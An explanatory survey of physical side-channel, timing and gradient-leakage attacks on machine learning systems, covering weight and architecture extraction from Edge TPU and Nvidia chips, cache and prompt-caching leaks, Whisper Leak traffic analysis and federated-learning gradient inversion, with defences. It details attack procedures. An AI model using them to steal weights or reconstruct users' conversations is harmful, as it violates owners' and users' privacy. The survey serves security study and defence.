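A commercial accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once, which mixes their signals. It also has a much faster clock than the microcontrollers in CSI NN, which ran at 20 and 84 megahertz. Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small GPU module for cameras and robots, runs at 920 megahertz, so a clock cycle lasts about a nanosecond, and an attacker needs at least five billion readings a second to see any leak.

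Timing is also less predictable. A GPU schedules groups of threads (parallel strands of a program) at run time, so the same multiplication happens at a slightly different moment in every trace. Manufacturers also disclose little about how their chips schedule work. Google, for example, has not published the internal design or instruction set of its Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices outside the data centre.

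Accelerators pack several low-precision numbers into one register, which can make a model's weights harder to guess. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a newer module, a single instruction multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds all four products to a running sum. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, but an attacker who sees only the new sum has to guess four weights together, which means 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations.

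### Layer settings from Google's Edge TPU

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the settings of each layer, not its weights. These settings include the layer's type, the number and size of its filters, and its activation function.

For TPUXtract, researchers removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral Dev Board, a small computer with an Edge TPU, and scanned the chip with an electromagnetic probe. A strong signal at 500 megahertz suggested that this was the chip's undisclosed clock speed. That speed fits Google's claim of 4 trillion operations a second. If the chip has a grid of 64 × 64 multiply-accumulate units, each doing two operations per cycle, it would perform about 4.1 trillion operations a second at 500 megahertz.

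A layer's trace depends on its own settings and on how much data the earlier layers pass to it. For instance, a pooling layer processes four times as much data after a layer with 32 filters as after one with 8. Earlier attackers trained a classifier in advance to recognise the traces. Kurian and colleagues considered 5,528 possible settings for a layer, so such a classifier would need that many categories for the first layer and about 30 million for the first two.

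TPUXtract avoids this by making its reference traces during the attack:

1. The attacker records one trace of the unknown network.
2. On the same type of chip, the attacker runs a one-layer network with each of the 5,528 settings and records a trace of each.
3. The attacker slides every reference along the unknown trace and picks the one with the highest correlation. The position of the match also shows where the layer begins.
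4. The attacker keeps that first layer, adds every possible second layer to it, and continues in this way until the unknown trace ends.

The effort therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers. Each layer takes about three hours, so MobileNet V1, with its 28 layers, takes three and a half days. The largest network in the tests had 242 layers and would take a month.

The attack averaged 99.91% accuracy across 18 networks for tasks such as image classification and object detection. It recovered 14 of them without an error and made small mistakes in the other four. In MobileNet V2, it got one of 308 settings wrong, giving a fully connected layer 963 neurons instead of 965.

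These figures don't include the connections between layers. Many networks have shortcuts that add or join the outputs of two layers, and the traces show that a shortcut exists but not where it starts. For additions, Kurian and colleagues found the source by setting the weights of candidate layers to zero and watching for a weaker signal. An attacker who could edit the victim's weights could usually read them too. The researchers therefore suggest zeroing layers indirectly, through chosen inputs or fault injection, but they didn't test this. The method failed for joined outputs. The accuracy tests assumed the attacker had guessed the connections correctly.

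A thief who has only the settings has an untrained network. This is worth little if the design is public, as MobileNet's is, but more if a company developed its own. The settings are also the starting point for stealing weights, because the attacks on Nvidia's chips assume the attacker already knows them. Kurian and colleagues reported the weakness to Google. They suggest inserting dummy operations at random points between layers so that the references no longer line up with the trace.

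### Weights from Nvidia's Jetson modules

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first attack to recover weights from a GPU through its physical emissions. The attacker needs the victim's device and a second device of the same kind to practice on, and must know the network's architecture.

The attack works because a GPU cannot compute a long sum in one step. Each thread keeps a running sum in a register and adds one or a few products at a time. Suppose the weights recovered so far have brought the sum to 1.2 and the next input is 0.5. The new sum will be 1.6 if the next weight is 0.8, and 1.0 if it is −0.4. The attacker predicts the bits of each possible sum and uses correlation analysis to compare the predictions with the traces, as on a microcontroller.

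To do so, the attacker has to find the moment when the GPU adds that product. Nvidia's code for neural networks is not public, so Horvath and colleagues disassembled it to learn the order of the additions. They then recorded two sets of traces on the practice device, identical except that the target weight stayed the same in one and changed at random in the other. The weight leaked at the moments when the two sets differed statistically. They also shifted the traces so that these moments lined up. The other threads still added noise at the same instant, but it was largely unrelated to the predictions and averaged out over enough traces.

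The best place for the probe turned out to be between capacitors in the power supply beside the chip, which is easier to find than a leaking spot on the chip itself. The target was a version of EfficientNet-B0:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
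| Recording | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning the traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

An attacker can recover all the weights from one set of traces and split the calculation across many computers. On the Jetson Nano, recovering 9,564 parameters at six minutes each would take one process about 40 days. The paper's summary table lists all of them as extracted, but its text describes the target as a single filter from the first two layers, so it is unclear whether the researchers ran the full calculation for every parameter.

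On the Orin Nano, BarraCUDA stopped after the first layer because the deeper ones combine four weights in each step. A separate test on a fully connected layer set three of every four inputs to zero, which left one unknown weight at a time. To do this deep inside a network, an attacker would have to find images that make the earlier layers output those zeros. ReLU already produces many zeros, but nobody has shown that this approach works on deeper layers in practice.

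The weights in these experiments were random, not trained. Horvath and colleagues expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first ones, but later simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of the BarraCUDA researchers, contradict this.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. Besides shuffling and masking, Horvath and colleagues propose a low-overhead obstacle for 16-bit networks. If the GPU starts each running sum at the neuron's bias instead of zero, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together.

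### Combining readings in Kraken

Newer GPUs do most of their neural network arithmetic in Tensor Cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on these units in a Jetson Orin Nano.

BarraCUDA predicted the emissions of one thread and treated the rest as noise. But threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and within a warp the same weight multiplies 16 different inputs at once. Kraken predicts the bit changes in all 16 results and adds them up, so its signal includes part of what BarraCUDA treated as noise.

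"Higher-order" analysis combines readings from different moments. A filter slides across the picture, so the chip uses each of its weights repeatedly within one trace. Suppose a weight of 3 multiplies 5 at one moment and 7 at another. The products, 15 and 21, contain four and three ones in binary, so the combined prediction is 7. A wrong guess of 5 gives 25 and 35, with three ones each, and a prediction of 6. Kraken adds the readings from the two moments, squares the result and correlates it with the combined predictions. Cryptographers developed this kind of analysis to defeat masking, but Kraken uses it to reduce the number of traces needed.

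With the probe directly over the chip and three of every four inputs again set to zero, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces for the warp method as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. For one weight, combining three moments reduced the number to about 10,000 traces.

Horvath and colleagues contrast this with the "millions of traces" that BarraCUDA required. The comparison is fair for 16-bit weights, but for 8-bit weights BarraCUDA also needed only about 300,000 traces on average, though on simpler units and at a lower clock speed. The clearest gain therefore comes from combining several moments, which Horvath and colleagues show for only a few weights.

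### What quantised weights give away

Before measuring anything, an attacker can learn a little about a model's weights from quantisation, the step in which developers shrink them to 8 bits. The largest number the format allows is 127, and the usual method scales all the weights so that the one furthest from zero becomes 127 or −127. For example, weights of 0.30, −0.12 and 0.60 are multiplied by 127/0.60 and rounded to 64, −25 and 127. Many models scale each small block of weights separately, so every block contains a 127 or −127.

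Horvath and colleagues present this information as important, but it doesn't reveal which weight in the block has the extreme value. If all values were equally likely, it would give the attacker about 2 of the 256 bits in a block of 32 weights.

### A language model at one metre

Kraken also examines an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The researchers pointed an antenna at the card from up to 100 centimetres away, behind glass, and tuned a radio receiver to the GPU's clock frequency. The data that the chip processes slightly change the strength of the signal at that frequency.

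Each token the model generated produced an easily visible burst in the trace, so an eavesdropper could count the tokens. The length of the bursts also gave some indication of how many requests the GPU was processing together.

Recovering the weights was much harder. The researchers picked one weight, the eighth, in each of three matrices in the first layer and assumed the attacker already knew the seven before it. They limited the search to 5,106 plausible values and recorded 2 million traces. The attack ranked the correct value first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. At one metre, it therefore identified one weight out of about a billion and narrowed down two others. The researchers say that exploiting the leak is "not yet practical", and a metal shield would block it.

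Setting inputs to zero made the attack on the small network manageable. An attacker can't do this with a language model, because they can choose only the words, and the first layer receives a fixed list of numbers for each word.

Text may be easier to steal than weights. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe close to a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer that ran the same Llama model on its ordinary processor. After training on traces of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", they could tell with 97.2% accuracy which of those words the model had just produced. Supply current can also show what kind of work a GPU is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a clamp-on probe on one Nvidia H200 in November to detect at least 99.9% of the five-second windows in which the operator was secretly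 training a small model.

### How far this is from a frontier model

Kraken puts the size of leading models at billions to trillions of weights. BarraCUDA's six minutes per weight is ten weights an hour for each process. At that rate, the calculation alone would take:

| Weights | One process | 10,000 processes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11,400 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 billion | 1.1 million years | 114 years |
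| 1 trillion | 11.4 million years | 1,140 years |

This estimate assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, that every weight takes as long as those in BarraCUDA's first two layers, and that the software gets no faster. The software probably will get faster. If the calculation time fell in proportion to the number of traces, from BarraCUDA's 20 million to Kraken's 100,000, 10,000 processes could do the calculations for a trillion weights in under six years. A government could afford that, so computing time isn't the strongest barrier.

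Measurement is a bigger problem. The figures in the table hold only if the traces contain enough information about every layer. That is very optimistic, because the number of traces needed grew quickly with depth in simulations by Qaiss and colleagues. Those simulations used image classifiers, and nobody has measured the same growth in a large language model. But if the number doubled with every layer, 40 more layers would multiply it by about a trillion.

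The weights are also spread over many chips. A trillion 8-bit weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, so they need at least eight H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each. BarraCUDA suggests that a model large enough to keep a whole GPU busy might require a separate probe for each of the GPU's processor blocks. An H200 has 132 of these, so eight would need over 1,000 probes. The thief would have to fit them inside running servers in a guarded data centre, without overheating the chips, and leave them there for weeks or longer.

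A customised model on a small device is a more realistic target. Many developers adapt an open model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two narrow matrices beside each large one. For a matrix of 2,048 × 2,048 weights, a typical LoRA adds 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 weights to the original 4.2 million. If the device stores the added weights separately, a thief needs to extract only those and can download the original model. At BarraCUDA's rate, 100 processes could calculate the 32,768 weights in about 33 hours, provided the traces were good enough.

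## Timing as a leak: Cache Telepathy and Whisper Leak

Reading a chip's emissions takes a probe or antenna near the device. Running time is easier to measure, because another program on the same computer, another customer of the same service or someone watching the network can do it with an ordinary clock.

### How running time comes to depend on secrets

Most timing leaks come from features that make models faster or more pleasant to use:

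- A processor keeps recently used code and data in a cache, a small memory that it can read much faster than DRAM. Programs share parts of the cache, so one program can tell from the speed of its own reads what another has just used.
- Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero. If 600 of a layer's 1,000 multiplications involve a zero, the chip does only 400. A picture that produces 300 zeros takes 700, so the time reveals something about the picture.
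- Companies that run language models often store the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt. When a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses them and replies sooner.
- Chatbots send an answer a few tokens at a time while the model is still writing. The size and timing of each message depend on the words in it.

### Cache Telepathy

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) used the cache to work out the architecture of image classifiers running on a CPU. The attacker runs a program on the same processor as the victim, for example as another customer of a cloud service. The attacker also has to know how the victim's software multiplies matrices, but most of that software is public.

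The attacker can watch the victim in two ways. Flush+Reload works if both programs share one copy of the multiplication code in memory. The attacker removes a piece of this code from the cache, waits 2,000 clock cycles and reads it again. If the read takes fewer than 75 cycles, the victim has used the code in the meantime, which brought it back into the cache. Prime+Probe needs no shared copy. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits and reads the data again. If the read takes more than 500 cycles, the victim's code has displaced some of that data.

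Large matrices don't fit into the cache, so the software cuts them into blocks of a known size and copies each block into a buffer before multiplying it. The attacker watches the copying functions and counts the blocks. In OpenBLAS, a popular open-source library, every block has P rows except the last two, which share the remaining rows equally. If the attacker counts n blocks, the number of rows is

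m = (n − 2) × P + 2 × (t_small / t_normal) × P

where t_small is the time for one of the last two blocks and t_normal the time for a full one. Suppose P is 100 and the attacker counts five blocks, the last two taking 70% as long as a full one. The matrix then has 3 × 100 + 2 × 70 = 440 rows.

Matrix sizes reveal the structure of each layer. In a convolution layer, one matrix has a row for every filter, and the second has D × R² rows, where D is the number of input feature maps and R is the filter width. If there are 64 input maps and the second matrix has 576 rows, R² is 9 and the filters are 3 × 3.

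For a matrix shorter than two full blocks, the attacker gets only a range of possible sizes. Yan and colleagues narrowed the range by using the fact that filter widths are whole numbers. In one layer of ResNet-50, they measured between 68 and 384 rows and about 118 input maps. The number of rows equals the number of input maps times the square of the filter width, and only a width of 1 fits the measured range, so the filters were 1 × 1.

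Before the attack, each convolution layer could have any of 352 settings (32 numbers of filters times 11 filter sizes). VGG-16 has five distinct convolution layers, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, possible architectures. ResNet-50 has far more because its layers can also be connected in many ways. The attack reduced these numbers as follows:

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
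| OpenBLAS, either method | 16 | 512 |
| Intel's MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| Intel's MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The starting figures are low because the researchers assumed that the attacker already knows the number and type of layers. But they also assumed that the number of filters is always a multiple of 64, which let them round away small errors. A network with less regular sizes would probably leave more candidates.

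The last row matters most for cloud customers, because most providers have turned off the memory sharing that Flush+Reload needs. MKL handles small matrices differently, and Prime+Probe could not track its operations on them. The experiment ran on a single workstation, with attacker and victim on separate cores, which is probably less noisy than a busy cloud server.

The attacker still doesn't have the weights, so they must train the candidates to find the best one. Yan and colleagues assumed two GPU-days per candidate at $3 an hour, so 16 candidates would cost about $2,000 to train, 512 about $74,000 and 6,144 over $884,000.

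### Reconstructing answers from the cache

Even when a GPU runs a language model, the CPU usually turns the output into text. The model produces each token as a number, and the CPU looks up the matching piece of text in a table. Different tokens are in different places in the table, so the lookup leaves traces in the cache that depend on the token. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, used those traces to reconstruct the answers of models running on people's own computers.

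The attacker needs to run a program on the same processor core as the victim's, but doesn't need administrator rights. The attacker uses Flush+Reload to detect when a lookup begins, then Prime+Probe to check the 64 sections of the core's smallest cache. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about 2,000 tokens share each section, and a single reading identified the right token less than 1% of the time. The researchers therefore sorted the readings into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate sequences of groups into text, which works because most possible word sequences make no sense.

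Another language model judged whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original. For complete answers, the success rate was about 56% to 87% in general conversations and 78% to 93% in medical ones, depending on the set-up. The attacker must first send the victim's model at least 250 requests to learn how its tokens appear in the cache. Some software rearranges the table whenever it restarts, so the attacker would have to repeat this step.

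### Fast replies from stored prompts

Stored prompts can leak information to someone who has only an account with the same provider. Suppose a lawyer sends a chatbot a long contract and a question about it. If a stranger later sends the same contract with a different question, the server can reuse its work on the contract, and the first token of the reply arrives sooner. The stranger can infer from the shorter delay that someone recently sent the contract. Unlike the batch backdoor of Küchler and colleagues, which also crossed the boundary between users, this attack requires no change to the model.

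Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 reply times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new ones. They found stored prompts at eight providers, seven of which shared them among all customers on at least one model.

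The researchers used average precision to measure how well an attacker could tell the two cases apart. Precision is the share of the attacker's positive verdicts that are correct, averaged here over every possible trade-off between catching more cases and making fewer mistakes. The attacker scored around 0.8 against most providers, with a range from 0.70 to 1.00, but did no better than guessing with short prompts. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them, such as no longer sharing stored prompts between customers.

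The attack confirms a text that the attacker already has. Gu and colleagues also tried to recover unknown text by guessing one token at a time, but they couldn't reliably detect when one more token matched. Repeating a measurement didn't help, because the server also stores the attacker's guess, so it replies quickly the next time even if the guess was wrong. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) reports 99% accuracy in detecting single tokens in a controlled setting. According to Gu and colleagues, that experiment had no network delays, cleared the stored prompts between measurements and took over 200 measurements per token on average.

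*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) reported a stronger result. They studied relays, companies that pass their customers' requests on to many model providers. A relay often sends everyone's requests through one account, so even a provider that separates its own customers treats all the relay's customers as one. Their main signal was the number of stored tokens that the provider reports with each reply, which, unlike timing, is free of network noise.

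In the basic test by Sun and colleagues, Alice sends a long random text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends something unrelated. If the four replies show 0, 5,000, 5,000 and 0 cached tokens, Bob's request reused the text cached from Alice's. If they show 0, 0, 5,000 and 0, the accounts have separate caches. On OpenRouter, a large relay, they found leaks between accounts for 12 of 28 models, which carried 33.7% of the volume.

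On one commercial route, they also recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted in a second account of their own. That goes beyond what Gu and colleagues achieved, but the text contained only 16 bits of information, equivalent to four options at each position. Ordinary prose has far more possibilities, so the result shows a danger mainly for forms and templates in which only a few details vary.

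### Whisper Leak

An observer on the network can't read encrypted messages but can see their length. The usual encryption for web traffic adds a fixed number of bytes to each message. If it adds 100 bytes and a chatbot sends its response in the pieces "Money", " laundering" and " is", the messages are 105, 111 and 103 bytes long, which reveals the length of each piece. *From Models to Services* (2026) summarises an earlier attack that used these lengths to reconstruct 29% of chatbots' responses and infer the topic of 55%.

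*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer of encrypted traffic could recognise one chosen topic, even if the model's provider puts several tokens into each message. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes of the encrypted messages and the intervals between them, then tested them on 20 versions of the question that were not used in training.

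In the paper's table, the best classifiers achieved an average precision of 98% or more on 13 models and 97.1% to 97.8% on four others, although the text lists all 17 as above 98%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Message sizes usually revealed much more than timing. On Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, and timing alone at most 64.3%. But on Google's Gemini models, which send many tokens at once, timing alone worked almost as well as sizes and timing together.

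False alarms are a bigger problem when the topic is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, and a classifier catches half of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, it finds 50 of the 100 cases and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about 95% of the flagged conversations are about something else.

McDonald and Bar Or project that at about this ratio, an observer of 17 models could catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. For eight of these models, the observer could catch half of the target conversations and still have no false alarms. For the other nine, catching half would mean that at most 10.5% of the flagged conversations were target conversations.

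These projections go well beyond the data. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test conversations would give exactly the 10.5% figure, so the perfect scores probably mean there were no false alarms among 2,340. The true false-alarm rate could still be around one in 1,000, as in the example above. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the work, also cautions that the amount and variety of the data limit the estimates. However, an observer who records many conversations by the same person could combine the results and become more certain.

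OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add random text of varying length to each message. Some other providers declined to act or never answered.

### Architecture, topic and text

| Attack | Where the attacker has to be | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Cache Telepathy | On the same processor | A short list of possible architectures |
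| Detokenization Leaks | On the same processor core | The approximate text of answers |
| Gu and colleagues' audit | At the same provider | Whether someone recently sent a known text |
| KeyPooling | At the same relay | The same, and in one test a short unknown text |
| Whisper Leak | On the network path | Whether a conversation is about one chosen topic |

Cache Telepathy mainly threatens the model's owner, while the other attacks mainly threaten users. Stored prompts can also reveal a little about a model's architecture. Gu and colleagues inferred from the timing that one of OpenAI's models for converting text into lists of numbers processes each token using only the tokens before it, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Whisper Leak reveals the least about each conversation but needs the least access, since the observer doesn't have to run a program or open an account.

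### Constant-time code

Constant-time code takes the same time and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. Maji and colleagues' version for microcontrollers was sometimes faster than the original, but the extra work depends on what the code has to hide. An accelerator that stops skipping zeros has to do all 1,000 multiplications in the earlier example instead of 400, two and a half times the work.

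Hiding the architecture is harder still because a larger layer takes more work, so the software would have to enlarge every layer to a common size. Yan and colleagues considered giving up blocks but rejected the idea because the cache would then be of little use.

The token table looks like a better candidate. The CPU could read the whole table for every token and keep only the entry it needs. The table's 128,000 entries of 32 bytes each total about 4 megabytes, which a desktop processor can read in under a millisecond. Generating a token typically takes 10 to 30 milliseconds, so the delay would probably be acceptable, although Weiss and colleagues did not test this defence.

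### Separate caches

Yan and colleagues recommend defending against their attack with Intel's Cache Allocation Technology, which can reserve parts of the shared cache for different programs. Each program then has less cache, and the researchers expect some loss of speed from such defences but did not measure it. Dividing the shared cache would not stop Detokenization Leaks, which uses a smaller cache inside the core. The owner could prevent two programs from running on one core at the same time, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25% to 35%.

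The simplest solution for stored prompts is to keep each customer's separate. Gu and colleagues expect this to reduce performance only slightly, since strangers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. *Mirage* (2026) objects that many customers use the same public templates and system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text), and that providers want to store these only once. It proposes that providers keep sharing stored prompts between customers and disguise the timing only when someone appears to be probing. This works only if the provider recognises the probing.

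Sun and colleagues propose a compromise that shares the public beginning of a prompt and separates everything after it. In a simulation based on 5,713 recorded requests, this raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%. A provider could also delay fast replies to match slow ones. The provider would still save computing power, but customers would lose the faster replies, and the delay would not hide the reported number of stored tokens.

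### Padding, batching and fake messages

McDonald and Bar Or measured how much each defence reduced the classifier's score on GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly longer messages |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

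Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk after padding. That is plausible for an observer searching millions of conversations for a rare topic, since false alarms would probably outnumber real cases. It is less reassuring for someone already under suspicion, because an observer checking only that person's conversations can tolerate more errors.

Batching worked better on most other models, but results varied. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens per message and still had scores of 99%. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens per message and had a score of 83.5%. At 50 tokens a second, a group of five appears every tenth of a second, which a reader would hardly notice, but a group of 55 takes more than a second.

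Sending messages of equal size at a fixed rate would hide much more, but it would use considerably more bandwidth and add considerable delay. An observer could still see how long the answer was, unless the provider padded that too. Users can avoid the word-by-word leak by turning off streaming where the service allows it, but they must then wait for the complete answer, and an observer can still see its total length and how long it took.

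## Private data recovered from gradients: Deep Leakage from Gradients

A chip's power use and running time reveal information that nobody meant to send. In federated learning, the leak is in the gradients that participants share on purpose, so an attacker can read it without measuring the chip's power use or running time.

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners, such as hospitals or phone users. In the version called federated SGD, a server sends the current weights to all participants. Each participant computes the gradient on its own data and sends it back. The server averages the gradients, adjusts the weights and starts the next round. In federated averaging, each participant instead takes several training steps on its own data and then sends back the changed weights.

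The attacker is usually the server's operator, who follows the rules but keeps the updates and studies them. Encrypting the connection doesn't stop this attacker, because the server is the intended recipient.

### Exact recovery from one layer

In a fully connected layer, neuron i computes

y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j + b_i

The error signal δ_i = ∂L/∂y_i measures how much the training error L changes when y_i rises slightly. Raising the weight W_ij by a small amount raises y_i by x_j times that amount, and raising the bias b_i raises y_i by the same amount. The chain rule therefore gives

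∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i x_j and ∂L/∂b_i = δ_i

Each row of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by one entry of the error signal, and the bias gradient is the error signal itself. Dividing a row by the matching entry of the bias gradient therefore recovers the input.

Suppose the private input is (2, −1) and a neuron's error signal is 0.5. The participant sends a weight gradient of (1, −0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5. The server needs only one neuron with a non-zero error signal to recover the input, because it can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient, which here gives (1/0.5, −0.5/0.5) = (2, −1).

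In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover the input in the same way through any number of fully connected layers. Most image classifiers begin with convolution layers, where the division doesn't work, but end with a fully connected layer. If the gradient was computed from a single image, the part from this last layer reveals the image's label, because with the usual training loss only the correct class has a negative error signal.

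The division also fails when the participant averages gradients over several inputs. If the participant adds a second input, (0, 3), with an error signal of 0.25, the weight gradients add up to (1, 0.25) and the bias gradients to 0.75. Dividing the first by the second gives about (1.33, 0.33), a mixture of the two inputs.

### Searching for data with the same gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced the division with a search that also works on convolution layers:

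1. The attacker starts with a random input x′ and a random label y′.
2. The attacker runs them through the model and computes their gradient.
3. The attacker measures how far this gradient is from the one the participant sent.
4. The attacker adjusts x′ and y′ to reduce the distance, and repeats the last three steps until the gradients match.

The objective is to find the x′ and y′ that minimise

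‖∂ℓ(F(x′, W), y′)/∂W − ∇W‖²

where F is the model, W its weights, ℓ the training loss and ∇W the participant's gradient. Ordinary training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. This attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data.

A model with a single weight shows how the search works and how it can fail. Suppose the model multiplies its input x by a weight of 1, the correct answer is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then (x − 1)x. A private input of 3 gives a gradient of 6. An attacker who starts with a guess of 2 gets a gradient of 2, finds that larger guesses bring the gradient closer to 6, and ends at 3. But an input of −2 also gives a gradient of 6, and an attacker who starts at 0 ends at −2. Real models have thousands or millions of weights, so a wrong input is much less likely to match every number in the gradient.

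Zhu and colleagues tested the search on pictures of digits, house numbers, small objects and faces, and recovered images almost identical to the originals. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was below 0.03 on all four datasets, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. They also attacked BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The search adjusted the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and then looked up the nearest real token for each. After 30 steps, the search had turned random words into an almost complete call for conference papers.

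The experimental conditions favoured the attacker. The search needs smooth second derivatives, so the researchers replaced ReLU in the image classifier with a smoother function and removed the strides, which make filters skip positions. All the networks had random, untrained weights. The attack worked on at most eight images at a time, at sizes up to 64 × 64 pixels. In its published summary of the reviews, NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, called it a borderline case and doubted that the attack would work on batched gradients.

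### Photographs from trained networks

Geiping and colleagues made the search work on deep, trained networks with ReLU. Such a network makes only small errors, so its gradients are small too, but their direction still depends on the picture. The researchers therefore compared directions and ignored size. Their search minimises

1 − ⟨g, g*⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g*‖) + α TV(x)

Here g is the gradient of the attacker's guess and g* is the participant's. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. TV(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which steers the search towards smooth rather than noisy pictures, and α sets how strongly.

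The attack recovered recognisable photographs from a trained ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers. The results depended heavily on the picture. The attack reconstructed two fish clearly but recovered almost nothing of a black swan, and it put some animals in the wrong place or duplicated them.

When gradients were averaged over a batch of 100 small images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the object. A participant could not know in advance which images averaging would protect. In another test, 100 local training steps on a single image did not make the reconstruction worse, although this network was untrained.

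### What the image attacks depended on

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that Geiping's attack relied on two pieces of information that participants need not share. One was the mean and variance of the activations in the private batch, which many networks use to rescale them during training. Without these statistics, the attack recovered nothing recognisable of a single large photograph, though it still recovered part of a batch of 16 small ones.

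Reconstructions also got worse when the attacker had to work out the labels as well as the images. An attacker can infer the labels from the gradient if every image in the batch has a different one, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a batch of 16 always contains repeats.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, measured more of these conditions. Larger batches, larger images, trained networks and repeated labels all weakened the attack. A deeper network could weaken it more than a large batch did, since one image on ResNet-50 was harder to recover than 64 on ResNet-18. They also derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error, part of which grows with the square root of the total number of pixels in the batch. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels raises that part sevenfold, as much as going from one image to 49. The proof assumes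 the search has no false solutions, which isn't true for real networks, but the experiments showed the same trend.

Guo and colleagues also tested the attack on several local training steps, under conditions less favorable to the attacker than Geiping's. They measured the results with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. With two passes over the data in batches of 16, the attack scored 0.53 if the server had the participant's training settings and could imitate them, and 0.14 if it treated the whole update as one gradient. In many systems the server sets these values, so a participant can't count on them being secret.

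Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) report the most sceptical results in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They attacked five modern classifiers at 224 × 224 pixels, with only one image to recover at a time and its label known to the attacker. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure. Three object detectors leaked nothing useful in normal training. Small design choices made a large difference. Of two versions of ResNet-18 that differed mainly in whether rescaling came before or after convolution, only one leaked recognisable pictures.

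To check whether a failed search only meant that the attacker had searched badly, Valadi and colleagues moved step by step from random noise to the true picture and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. For the detector YOLOv8-nano, at least one random step reduced the mismatch more than the step towards the true picture in 97% of comparisons, so the gradient gave the search almost no guidance.

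The conclusion that recovering images from modern networks is improbable applies to a server that follows the rules and has no generative model trained on similar pictures. An earlier attack, GradViT, reconstructed 224 × 224 images from vision transformers using statistics from another trained network.

### Servers that change the model

A malicious server can avoid many of these obstacles by sending participants a model designed to leak their data. *Robbing the Fed* (2021) describes a server that inserts a fully connected layer and recovers individual images exactly from an averaged gradient.

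Suppose a batch contains two pictures with average brightness 0.3 and 0.6. The server adds one neuron that is active above 0.2 and another above 0.5. It gives both the same outgoing weights, so that each picture produces the same error signal in every neuron it activates. The first neuron's gradient contains both pictures, and the second neuron's contains only the brighter one. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves only the darker picture, scaled by its error signal. Dividing by the difference between the two bias gradients removes the scaling and recovers the picture. With enough neurons, the server can separate most pictures in a large batch.

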